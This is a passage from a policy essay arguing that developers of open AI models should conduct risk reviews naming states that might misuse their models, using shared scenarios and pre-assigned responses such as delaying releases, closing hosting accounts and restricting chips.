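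Developers would have reason to dislike such a review, because naming an ally as a possible future enemy may offend a government that buys their products. The published version might therefore have to describe types of state and leave the names to a confidential annex. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to choose low probabilities. Governments could require outside reviewers, but the current American plan exempts open models even from its voluntary testing. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that this is no reason to exempt their developers from requirements to reduce risk.

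It would help if developers used the same scenarios, so that none could excuse its own release by pointing to a rival's. A shared review could assess what that government could do with all the open models available to it, and how much the next release would add.

If one of the scenarios came true, the review would reopen. The developer could delay its next model and warn the organisations most likely to become targets. Hosting companies could close accounts, and governments could restrict chips and rented computing. These steps would be faster if the review had already named who was responsible for each.
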